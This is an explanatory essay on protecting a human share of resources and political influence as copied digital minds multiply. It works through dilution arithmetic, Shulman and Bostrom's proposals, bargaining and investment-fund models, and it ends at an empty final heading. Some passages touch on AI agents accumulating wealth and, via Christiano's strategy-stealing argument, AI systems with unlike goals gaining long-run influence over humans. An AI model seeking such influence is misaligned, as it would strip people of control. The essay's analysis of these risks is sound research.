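# Protecting a human share of resources and influence against the growth of digital populations

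## How a copied population shrinks human shares

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter for its own sake. It could be an emulation, which simulates one person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does, or an AI with a quite different design. People disagree about whether any present system qualifies. Several authors have asked what would happen to humans if such minds became common. Some propose a reserved human share, a part of the world's resources or political influence that would stay with humans however many digital minds came to exist.

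The worry behind these proposals starts with how quickly digital minds could be copied. A human takes nine months to gestate and about twenty years to grow up. Copying a digital mind means starting another instance from its stored state, which requires hardware and energy, and the new instance immediately has all the skills of the old one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that builders could keep adding hardware as long as its output paid for its manufacture. A digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

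Many human institutions would cope badly with a copied population because they divide things by headcount. A per-capita rule gives each individual an equal part of a total, such as one vote or one basic income. Under such a rule, the human share falls as digital claimants arrive, even if no one takes anything from humans. This is called dilution, as it is when a company issues new shares.

### The headcount formula

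Let H be the number of biological humans who have no running digital copies, and D the number of digital minds. Then

human share = H / (H + D)

Take, purely as an illustration, 8.3 billion humans, roughly the present world population, and one million digital minds whose number doubles every month.

| Months elapsed | Digital minds | Human share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% |
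| 10 | 1.02 billion | 89% |
| 13 | 8.19 billion | 50.3% |
| 14 | 16.4 billion | 34% |
| 20 | 1.05 trillion | 0.8% |
| 27 | 134 trillion | 0.006% |

Humans become a minority just after month 13. Their share is below 1% by month 20 and below 0.01% by month 27. It changes little for most of the first year and then collapses. Once D is much larger than H, each doubling of D cuts the human share in half.

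The doubling time affects these dates far more than the starting number does. Starting with a thousand digital minds instead of a million would delay each threshold by only ten months, but a population that doubled yearly instead of monthly would take 13 years to overtake humanity instead of 13 months. More human births would make little difference, since even doubling the human population to 16.6 billion would delay each threshold by only one month.

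D is also harder to determine than H. Shulman and Bostrom remark that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If it is another instance, a million copies of one mind could count as one person, and the formula would give a very different result.

### Equal incomes and equal votes

Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to a tax-funded universal basic income, a common proposal for a world in which AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do, everyone receives it, and the stipend equals the budget divided by H + D. Suppose the budget is fixed and the stipend starts at ten times what a human needs to survive. It falls to bare survival level when digital minds outnumber humans nine to one, which in the illustration happens about three months after the two populations become equal. If a digital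 mind can live on less, copying can continue well past that point, and the stipend falls towards the cost of keeping a digital mind running.

The new minds would pay taxes too, but producers may keep making them until a mind's wage only just covers the cost of running it, which would leave little to tax. Humans could not live on so low a wage, so those without property would depend on the stipend to survive.

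In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, David Mathers doubts that fairness demands an equal stipend. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A state could likewise pay humans more because a human body costs more to maintain.

This seems right, but it does not reduce the total cost. If each of H humans needs h and each of D digital minds needs d, the state owes hH + dD, and the second term still grows with every copy. Once the money runs short, someone has to decide whom to pay, and a rule that sought the most benefit per dollar would favour whoever is cheapest to sustain. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a grant that would support a human for a day could support a digital mind for a year.

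Mathers complains that the paper gives almost no evidence that digital life is so cheap, and a rough calculation supports him in part. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. It lists Nvidia's B200 chip at a peak of 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second and a power draw of 1,000 watts. That comes to about 220 watts per mind, roughly twice what a resting human body uses. At the report's electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one mind for a year costs about 390 dollars, before cooling or the price of the chip, which is less than rent and food cost in a rich country. But a gap as wide as a year to a day would require much better chips, or minds that need much less computation than a brain.

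Equal votes would shift power to digital minds sooner than equal stipends would exhaust a budget. In the illustration, digital minds have a simple majority just after month 13. They pass two thirds of the electorate a month later and three quarters about two weeks after that, so a constitution that only a large supermajority can amend would protect humans for just a few weeks longer than ordinary law. Shulman and Bostrom stress that such a majority would control the system of property rights as well as transfer payments. Digital voters could therefore change the property rights even of humans who live off land or investments and need no stipend.

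All of this presupposes that digital minds get the vote. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, found that respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited ten years after the first digital mind. Nor would a digital majority have to vote as a bloc. Some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. A million copies of a single mind probably would agree on most things, however, and the real winner might then be whoever paid for the copies. (Shulman and Bostrom expect constitutions to adapt, for instance by making people share one vote with their duplicates.)

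Shulman and Bostrom think a society could keep a basic income above human subsistence only by favouring humans over digital minds with equal or greater claims, restricting how many digital minds anyone may create, or doing some of both. A reserved human share is a way of favouring humans.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling share does not have to make anyone poorer. If humans went from owning everything to owning 1% of an economy a thousand times as large, they would be ten times as rich. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to multiply total wealth by many orders of magnitude, so they can consider a division that leaves humans 0.01% of resources.

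Whether humans would gain in practice depends on how they hold their share. Under a per-capita rule, each human receives the total divided by the population, H + D, so this amount rises only if the total grows faster than the population. Copying that continues until wages fall to running costs tends to lower the average. A human who owns part of the economy outright is better placed, as long as the law continues to recognise the ownership, because a shareholder's dividend is not divided among the whole population.

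For some goods, economic growth cannot make up for a smaller share. Political influence exists only as a share, so one vote carries less influence in an electorate of a trillion than in an electorate of a million. The Earth's surface is fixed in total, so a smaller share of it means a smaller area.

### More minds, or minds that benefit more

Even a small number of digital minds could put pressure on human shares. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, a less pejorative term than the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster". They describe many ways to build one. Fast hardware might let a mind experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers might remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasures. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers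 might also create a mind whose wants take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

However, the first item on the list is reproductive capacity, and Mathers objects that this conflates two claims. The expected number of digital minds is a reason to think they will produce most of the world's well-being, but no reason to think that any one of them gets more out of a dollar than a human does, as the definition requires, or that they do so as a group. He allows that the passage may just be in the wrong part of the paper.

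Mathers is correct about the definition, and the difference matters for policy. A per-capita rule counts a super-beneficiary once, like anyone else. Under that rule, humans lose share only when digital minds become more numerous, so a limit on copying would stop the loss. If a state instead divides resources by how much each recipient would benefit, the human share becomes H / (H + wD), where H and D are the numbers of humans and digital minds, and w is the benefit to a digital mind relative to a human. With w at 1,000, 8.3 million digital minds have as large a claim as all of humanity, and a limit on copying would have to be extremely strict to make any difference. Low running costs raise both D and w, since a given sum then pays for more copies and does more good for each.

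Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents did not expect super-beneficiaries to matter soon. The survey asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that the comparison was meaningful. But few engaged with the published arguments, and Caviola and Saad could not tell whether they had rejected them or didn't know about them. The question was also narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's definition, which includes minds of ordinary capacity that are very cheap to run. For at least the first decade, the number of digital minds seems more likely to put pressure on human shares than super-beneficiaries do.

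### How many digital minds to expect

Shiller calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad's survey respondents gave a median probability of 4.5% that a digital mind would exist by the end of that year, 40% that one would exist by 2040, and 73% that anyone would ever create one. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

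The survey then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to estimate how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. If these medians are treated as points on a single curve, total digital welfare capacity would double about every five weeks in the second year, slowing to every six months between years five and ten. That is slower than the monthly doubling in the illustration, but digital minds would still match the welfare capacity of all humanity about six or seven years after the first one was built.

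These figures warrant caution. They measure capacity for welfare, so a few minds with very high capacity could count as much as many ordinary ones. The averages, 89 years for a billion and nearly 500 for a trillion, are far longer than the medians, even after excluding everyone who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously.

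The last median estimate, a trillion minds, may also exceed the available computing power. At 10^15 operations a second each, those minds would need 10^27, about thirty times what Shiller's moderate scenario projects for the whole world in 2050. More efficient software could narrow the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

Shiller counts individual digital minds by outward signs: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to navigate an environment, learning, and general intelligence. A system can qualify without being conscious. For the main estimate, Shiller takes possible uses one at a time, from virtual friends and assistants to employees and simulated characters, guesses when products will arrive and how many people will adopt them, and adds up the results. The median total is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050.

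With 8.3 billion humans, the median estimate for 2050 would leave humans with 86% of the combined human and digital population. The mean estimate of 12.1 billion digital minds would leave them with 41%. The upper bound of 91.3 billion would leave them with 8%, and Shiller reaches it by assuming that every category hits its own ceiling at once. All three shares are far above 0.01%.

Shiller's other method is to project the world's total computing power, guess what fraction will go to digital minds, and divide by what one mind needs. Mid-range assumptions give between 3 million and 20 billion minds active at one time in 2050. The full range of assumptions gives between about a thousand and 222 trillion, so only the most extreme combinations reach the last row of the illustration. Shiller concludes that the number will probably depend more on demand than on hardware.

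Demand for conscious minds is also uncertain. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, raises the possibility that the designs that produce consciousness have little or no commercial value. If so, the future population of AI systems could be enormous but include few beings with claims of their own.

Shiller's use-based model covers minds that people choose to have made for some purpose. It leaves out autonomous agents that reproduce, although Shiller notes that these could become very numerous if no regulation stopped them. This omission matters for dilution because demand for companions and assistants stops growing once people have enough, while minds that copy themselves, or that earn their owners a profit with each extra copy, could keep multiplying until they ran out of hardware, energy or profitable work.

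## The proposed human shares and what they amount to

A reserved human share belongs to a defined group of humans, the protected class, and does not shrink when digital minds are copied. If the share is 10%, digital minds would divide the other 90% among themselves whether there were a million of them or a trillion, so copying would dilute their parts instead of the humans' share.

A guaranteed minimum income works differently, because its total cost rises with every digital mind that can claim it. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. If only humans can claim the income, it becomes a kind of reserved share based on what a human needs.

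A limit on copying holds down the number of digital minds but leaves the per-capita rule in place. Humans would start losing share again as soon as somebody relaxed or evaded the limit.

Ordinary private property comes closer, because an owner's dividend does not shrink when the population grows. But property need not stay with humans, since owners can sell it, lose it or leave it to a digital heir. Humans who own no property receive no dividend. Present ownership also covers very little of future resources. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of these, even within the Solar System, lie in outer space, where existing property and territorial arrangements offer no stable framework.

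### Three policies and three minimum levels

In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, would find C about 99.99% as good as B. They add that from an ordinary human perspective, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. C would therefore come close to the best outcome by both standards, while A and B would each do very badly by one. Shulman and Bostrom give no reason for choosing 0.01% over 0.1% or 0.001%, and the figure seems to be only an illustration.

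The *Propositions* repeat this comparison and add three minimum levels for humanity:

- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
- Incumbent humanity controls a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, "e.g. 10%", with a broad distribution.

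Bostrom and Shulman call the cases for these levels "plausible but decreasingly strong", so they regard the case for 10% as the weakest. They do not spell the cases out. They offer the whole document "very tentatively", to invite discussion, and say they are not ready to endorse its contents with confidence.

The levels are hard to compare because each uses a different unit. A fantastically good life is a standard of living, so the share it requires depends on the size of the economy. If such a life costs a hundred times today's average income, providing it for everyone would take 1% of an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, or 0.01% of one a million times as large. The quadrillionth is a share for each person, so the total rises with the number of people entitled to it, while the 10% is for humanity as a whole, so more people would mean less for each.

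Bostrom and Shulman also think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that they should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, giving each a quadrillionth would total 0.01%, the same as policy C.

### The shares on one scale

The table below shows what the proposals with specific figures would mean for the 8.3 billion people alive now. The last column gives the number of digital minds above which humans would get more from the reserved share than from an equal division by headcount.

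| Proposal | Total for humans | Quadrillionths per person | Stars per person | Better than equal division above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 0.00083% | 1 | 400,000 | 1,000 trillion digital minds |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12 | 4.8 million | 83 trillion |
| 10% for humanity | 10% | 12,000 | 4.8 billion | 75 billion |

The star counts use an estimate of about 4 × 10^20 reachable stars from *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. A star is reachable if a probe launched from Earth today could get there before the expansion of the universe carried the star away for good.

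That number depends on how fast probes can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation already spread across many stars could start colonising the entire reachable universe with relative ease. According to a LessWrong discussion of their paper, 116 million galaxies are within reach at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it. With 100 billion stars per galaxy, the faster speed gives Arbital's figure. At the slower speed, a quadrillionth would be about 12,000 stars instead of 400,000. Because no probe can outrun light, the upper limit is the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass, which *A Map of the Universe* puts at about 2 × 10^21. A quadrillionth of that would be about two million stars.

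Even the smallest of these shares is enormous by present standards. Arbital estimates, on very rough assumptions, that the energy of one star could support at least 10^25 human-equivalent lives.

The last column of the table matters more in the near term. Under an equal division, humans would hold more than 0.01% until there were 83 trillion digital minds. Even at Shiller's upper bound for 2050, they would hold 8%. If a government adopted policy C as an exact allocation in that year, humans would lose almost everything an equal division would have given them. So 0.01% makes sense as a minimum that humans could exceed, or as their share of the far larger resources of the distant future. The 10% level would begin to help humans at about 75 billion digital minds, which is within Shiller's range.

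### Is 0.01% almost as good as everything?

Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they get from a very rich economy to the figure of 90%. He guesses that they rely on diminishing returns, with further resources adding little once every human has a high standard of living. If so, the claim depends on how fast returns diminish.

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Set the value of today's level of wealth at zero, and let future wealth be 10^N times today's. If humans keep everything, the value to them is N. Under policy C they have 10^(N−4) times today's wealth, which is worth N − 4. Therefore

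value of C / value of A = (N − 4) / N

When N is 4, humans under policy C are exactly as rich as today and the ratio is zero. The ratio reaches 90% only when N is 40.

The result is very different if value levels off towards a ceiling. One simple formula for this is 1 − 1/W, where W is human wealth as a multiple of today's. Under this formula, being ten times as rich as today provides 90% of the maximum value.

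| Total wealth, relative to today | Human wealth under C | C relative to A, logarithmic value | C relative to A, value with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10 times today's | 20% | 90% |
| 10^6 | 100 times | 33% | 99% |
| 10^10 | 1 million times | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 10^20 | 10^16 times | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 10^40 | 10^36 times | 90% | over 99.99% |

On the logarithmic assumption, "90+%" requires wealth to grow by a factor of about 10^40, which would take roughly the whole reachable universe plus a great deal of further technological progress. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. If all 4 × 10^20 reachable stars were as bright as the Sun (most are dimmer) and wealth rose in proportion to energy use, N would be about 34 and the ratio 88%. Raising N to 40 would then take technology that gets a million times as much wealth from each unit of energy.

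These percentages also depend on which level of wealth counts as zero. If that level is a hundredth of today's, policy C scores 67% instead of 60% in an economy 10^10 times as large as today's.

Some human wants may not have diminishing returns at all. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more and more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. For such a person, policy C is 0.01% as good as policy A. Other people want positional goods, such as more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. Policy C doesn't change their position relative to a human rival whose holdings shrink in proportion, but it guarantees that they lose to a rival that is a digital mind.

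There is little evidence on whether very rich people run out of selfish uses for money. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing the principal, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. This is weak evidence that people run out of selfish uses only at very high levels of wealth, if ever, though the money that billionaires neither give away nor spend may just be invested in their companies.

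Bostrom once doubted that satiation comes early. In an older paper, "Astronomical Waste", he suggested that advanced technology might give humans new and very resource-intensive ways to reach high levels of well-being. Mathers sees a tension with his later view but not a contradiction, since Bostrom hedged both statements.

For someone who mainly wants health, security, company and a comfortable home, value with a ceiling seems the better model, and policy C would easily pass 90%. Most people alive today probably fit that description, but they may not after being rich for a thousand years.

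### What a total utilitarian gives up

The other half of the claim assumes that value is linear in resources, so that giving up 0.01% of the resources means giving up 0.01% of the value. Small departures from linearity hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources it uses, in which case a few giant minds would be the best use of resources. If value rose with the square of resources, policy C would give up 0.02% of the value instead of 0.01%. The assumption matters more at the 10% level, where a total utilitarian would lose 10% of the value if the relationship were linear and 19% if it were squared.

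How humans use their share could matter more than its size. In the 99.99% figure, the human share has roughly zero value to a total utilitarian, but its value could be negative. If somebody used the whole 0.01% to create misery, and each unit of resources produced a thousand times as much harm as a unit spent on super-beneficiaries produces good, the harm would offset about 10% of the achievable value. Shulman and Bostrom partly anticipate this, since they want any consensus policy to include measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if those measures set back human interests somewhat.

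### Reasons to compromise

Shulman and Bostrom recommend making A and B less likely and C more likely, whether to hedge against moral error, to reflect the variety of moral views, to take account of game theory, or simply as realpolitik.

The argument from moral error starts from uncertainty about population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On a total view, creating a happy being is good in the same way as making an existing one happier. On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and creating them is wrong if it harms existing humans.

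Someone who gives each view some credence can use different methods to decide how to act. One method multiplies the stakes under each view by the probability that the view is correct. The total view then almost automatically prevails because it counts astronomically many possible lives, so even a person who thought it probably false would give everything to super-beneficiaries. Another method gives each view influence in proportion to its probability and looks for the compromise that imagined supporters of the views would reach by bargaining. Existing humans then keep something, since meeting their needs takes few resources. Shulman and Bostrom find this kind of result more plausible, and would set aside at least some resources for existing humans even if super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

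Mathers thinks Shulman and Bostrom dismiss the rival to the total view too quickly. They reject strict person-affecting views because these imply we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But one can hold that creating happy people is morally neutral without holding that an act is good only if it benefits some particular person. If Mathers is right, the total view deserves less confidence than their discussion suggests, and the case for a human share gets stronger.

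This argument is strongest before any super-beneficiaries exist. Once they do, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, the person-affecting complications "drop away", because the super-beneficiaries are then existing people too. But there would still be doubt about whether digital minds are conscious. Mathers notes that some theories of consciousness seem to imply that nothing without biological neurons is conscious. If one of those theories is true, policy B would give the whole universe to beings with no experiences, while policy C would keep some conscious life in it. A human share would insure against that outcome, and people could want this insurance however well the digital minds appeared to be doing.

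People can accept the argument from variety without doubting their own views. Forethought imagines a society in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group gets the Milky Way, the second gets every other accessible galaxy, and both end up with a future very close to the best they could hope for. The Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, or between 12 and 48 for each living human. Each person's share would be thousands of times smaller than a quadrillionth of all reachable stars.

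Such a bargain works because the groups want different things. People who care about their own surroundings and century lose little by giving up distant galaxies, while a total utilitarian does not mind where or when well-being occurs. Forethought argues that there would be little to gain from trade if both sides wanted as many galaxies as possible.

Both sides also have an interest in avoiding conflict, and policy C does not need to be "90+%" as good as A for a compromise to serve them both. Suppose that without an agreement one side will take everything. If value is logarithmic and the economy grows to 10^10 times today's size, policy C is worth 60% as much to humans as A. If humans count losing as no worse than life today, they should prefer a guaranteed C unless their chance of winning is above 60%. A total utilitarian should prefer a guaranteed C unless the chance of B is above 99.99%.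 Both sides therefore do better with the compromise whenever the human chance of winning is between 0.01% and 60%. Because humans might not survive policy B at all, they would have reason to accept C even at some odds above 60%.

### Some share, but how large?

One objection is that these arguments support some human share without fixing its size. They seem to fit a quadrillionth each, policy C and 10% equally well, though 10% is 12,000 times as much as a quadrillionth each. Moral uncertainty gives a specific share only to someone who already has precise credences and a settled method for acting on them. The result of bargaining, as Forethought stresses, depends heavily on how strong the parties are and on what would happen if they failed to agree.

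The share humans could negotiate depends heavily on their chance of winning a fight. Under the assumptions of the last example, if humans have an even chance of winning, both sides would prefer any human share between 0.001% and 50% to a fight. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, which here is about 5%. If the human chance of winning falls to 1%, the same rule gives about 0.06%.

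Timing also matters, because, as Forethought points out, people may accept a small share while they still lack basic goods but ask for much more once they are rich and want only things they can never have enough of. A party willing to damage what the other side values can also extort a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom warn that using bargaining power to weigh one being's preferences against another's comes "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right. A share set purely by bargaining would have the same defect.

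The best reply is that a rule can be justified even when its exact number is not. A country needs a voting age, even though no one can prove that it should be 18 instead of 17 or 19. The worst mistake with a human share would be to set it at zero, and avoiding that mistake means giving up very little. Doubling the share from 0.01% to 0.02% would lose another 0.01% of the achievable value, by a total utilitarian's measure. If the value humans can get from resources has a ceiling and the economy is large enough, the doubling would also make almost no difference to humans, so neither side has much reason to fight over it.

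This reply works well for small shares but is weak for a 10% share. If the human share rose from 0.01% to 10%, a total utilitarian would lose about a tenth of everything, and humans would gain almost nothing if the value they get from resources levels off. On the logarithmic assumption they would gain a good deal, going from 60% to 90% of the value of having everything in an economy 10^10 times today's. Anyone who wants 10% therefore has to argue either that human wants keep growing with wealth or that humans have some prior claim to the resources, and neither follows from the reasons for compromise.

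## A fixed fraction compared with a fixed amount

A promise of 10% could mean 10% of whatever exists at each later date, or 10% of what exists on the day of the promise. In a growing economy the two soon come apart. Let R(t) be the total at time t, which might be the world's wealth or its yearly output. A reserved human share could then take three forms:

- A fixed fraction. Humans get f × R(t), so their share is f at every date.
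- An uninvested endowment. Humans get a stock of assets worth E, once, and leave it idle. Their share is E / R(t).
- An invested endowment. Humans get the stock once, invest it, and spend part of it each year.

Each time the total doubles, the share held by an endowment that doesn't grow is halved. After ten doublings, a generous initial share of 10% becomes 10% / 1,024, or about 0.01%, which is the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. If the total grows at 30% a year, this takes about 26 years.

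### When an invested endowment keeps its share

Suppose the fund earns a return r and pays out a part c of itself each year, while the total grows at rate g, with all three compounding continuously. The fund is then worth E0 exp((r − c)t) and the total is R0 exp(gt). Dividing one by the other gives the human share:

s(t) = s0 exp((r − c − g)t)

where s0 = E0 / R0 is the share at the start. The table begins with 10% and runs for a century.

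| Return r | Growth g | Spending c | Share after 100 years | Fund, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 11 trillion times |
| 30% | 30% | 2% | 1.35% | 1.4 trillion times |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.07% | 72 billion times |
| 25% | 30% | 0% | 0.07% | 72 billion times |
| 32% | 30% | 2% | 10% | 11 trillion times |

With returns and growth both at 30%, a fund that spends just 2% a year loses more than six sevenths of its share. The people living off it would hardly feel poor, since it has grown more than a trillionfold. (A century at 30% is an extreme case. If energy use rose in step with wealth, it would reach about half the output of the Sun.)

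The fund can maintain its share only if c ≤ r − g, meaning that its spending rate is no higher than its rate of return minus the growth rate. If returns only equal growth, any spending reduces the share, and if returns are lower than growth, the share falls even with no spending.

### Returns and saving after automation

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so returns fell and wages rose as owners added machines. Once robots and AI can do every job, they argue, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%. How income is divided then depends almost entirely on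 how much people save and what returns they earn. Income shares stabilise only if everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return.

If all income comes from capital, total wealth grows at the average return minus the average rate of spending. For a fund that earns the average return, r − g is therefore the rate at which owners in general spend, so the condition c ≤ r − g means that the fund keeps its share as long as it spends no faster than they do. Returns equal growth only if owners in general spend almost nothing.

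Digital minds might come close to that. When Patel interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026, Trammell said that whoever never tires of having more capital will save more than others and eventually hold most of the wealth. Patel suggested that selection would favour AI-run firms and agents that grow, and that a few of them would be enough for this to happen. Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake, since industrial magnates have tended to buy things and build libraries, but agreed that a real desire to accumulate it would have the effect Patel described. Trammell answered that such people have always existed but haven't taken over the economy because their heirs or foundations spent the money. Digital minds need not have heirs, so their wealth might not be spent in this way.

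The human fund might also earn less than average. Trammell and Patel note that some investments have fixed costs and are open only to large private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A single fund with a tenth of the world's wealth would have no trouble making such investments, though millions of small accounts might.

It could still invest in the wrong assets. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares humans to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power. Much of the growth went to new kinds of firm that were hard to value from outside, and no one could buy a share of all of them. A commenter objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Both claims can be true, since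 a family can stay rich for two centuries while its share of national wealth shrinks. In the interview with Patel, Trammell was more hopeful about buying a share of everything, and guessed that this would keep getting easier for ordinary investors.

Investing cautiously can also shrink a fund's share. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much risk an investor should take to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own almost everything in the very long run. Trustees of a fund on which all humans depended would probably take less risk than the rule recommends. As the table shows, if a fund earned 25% in an economy growing at 30%, its share would be 0.07% at the end of the century, even if it paid nothing out.

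### Spending that grows more slowly than the fund

The table is too gloomy in one respect, because it assumes that humans always spend the same percentage of the fund. Two per cent of a fund that has grown a trillionfold is a great deal of money, and humans might not want to spend it all. Suppose that spending starts at a fraction c0 of the fund and then grows at a rate k, which is lower than the return. If returns equal growth, the human share settles at

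s0 (1 − c0 / (r − k))

With r at 30% and c0 at 2%, constant spending leaves humans with 9.3% of the total permanently. If spending grows by 10% a year, it becomes 22,000 times larger in a century, and humans still keep 9%.

This fits a remark in *The strategy-stealing assumption* by Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher. Christiano examines the assumption that whatever strategy an AI with goals unlike ours might use to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. He expects people who care less about the long run to lose some influence to AI systems that care more, but only once. The formula gives the same result, provided that humans earn the same return. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such plans, doubted in the comments that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If so, r is less than g, and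 saving more only slows the decline in the human share.

### Does capital grow without limit?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the outcome Trammell and Patel describe holds only under narrow conditions. For capital's share of income to approach 100%, either humans must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must accumulate without limit. Capital accumulates without limit only if the return on one more machine exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5% a year. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete, so cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value in a year. The next machine would then have to earn at least 33% a year, forever. If land or energy ran short, returns would drop below that level and accumulation would stop, perhaps with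 capital taking 70 or 80% of income.

Trammell and Patel do not say how long growth would last. They too expect natural resources to become the bottleneck near technological maturity, the point where little remains to invent, so the dispute is largely about how far away that point is.

Albrecht's world is much safer for an invested endowment. Once accumulation stops, g is zero and the return after depreciation settles at the 3 to 5% that savers demand. The fund could then spend its whole return every year and keep its share forever. But a long boom beforehand would already have reduced that share, and humans could win back what they had lost only by spending less than the return.

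### Risks and incentives

The table below compares the three forms, taking the fixed fraction as a fraction of output.

| | If the total grows | If the total shrinks | Effect on production | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction | Share constant | Payments shrink with it | Works like a permanent tax | All output, every year |
| Uninvested endowment | Share falls | Stock unchanged, share rises | None after the transfer | Only the stock |
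| Invested endowment | Share constant if c ≤ r − g | Depends on what the fund owns | None after the transfer | The fund, and g to set its spending |

The number of digital minds matters to all three only through its effect on the total.

A small fraction gives little protection if the economy stays small or collapses. World output is about 110 trillion dollars a year, and 0.01% of that would pay each living human about $1.30 a year. In a collapse, land and stored food would still be useful, but an invested fund would lose value if it held shares in the firms that failed.

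A fixed fraction acts like a tax because a producer who owes humans 10% of output keeps only 90% of anything extra it makes. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, growth comes from saving, so the loss compounds. Suppose digital minds earn 30% and reinvest everything. If humans take 10% of output and consume it, growth drops to 27%, and after a century the economy is a twentieth of the size it would have been. If humans take 0.01% instead, the economy is only 0.3% smaller than it would have been. Humans could also avoid most of the loss by reinvesting what they receive.

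The effect of a fixed fraction also depends on whether it is taken before or after depreciation. Suppose a machine must earn 33% to be worth building, of which 30 points cover depreciation. A 10% claim on gross output raises the required return to 36.7%, while a 10% claim on income after depreciation raises it only to 33.3%.

Albrecht's objection to capital taxes goes further, and it applies to a human fraction while humans still earn wages. If savers require a given return after tax, they will build less capital until they get it, and workers with fewer machines earn less. In a simple long-run model, capital gets 70 of every 100 units of output and human workers get 30. If humans also claim 10% of capital's income, output ends up 22% lower. Wages fall to 23.5 and the payments bring in 5.5, so humans receive 29 in total, down from 30.

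That result holds only while people have wages to lose. Once human labour earns nothing, the payments clearly leave people better off, even if the economy is smaller. This favours introducing a large fraction late, after wages have mostly gone, although humans may by then be too weak to insist on it.

Trammell and Patel mention that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, since it takes the same fraction of spending at every date. Humans could claim a fraction of what digital minds consume, but the claim would be worth little if those minds reinvested nearly everything and so consumed little. It would also lead to disputes over whether a digital mind that copies itself is consuming or investing.

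A producer could also move to escape a human claim on its output. Trammell and Patel expect automated capital to be very mobile, because factories will no longer need to be near workers, and they mention international waters and outer space as possible refuges. The claim would have to be enforceable in those places too. An endowment needs to be transferred only once, though humans must then keep control of it.

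### Who keeps the accounts

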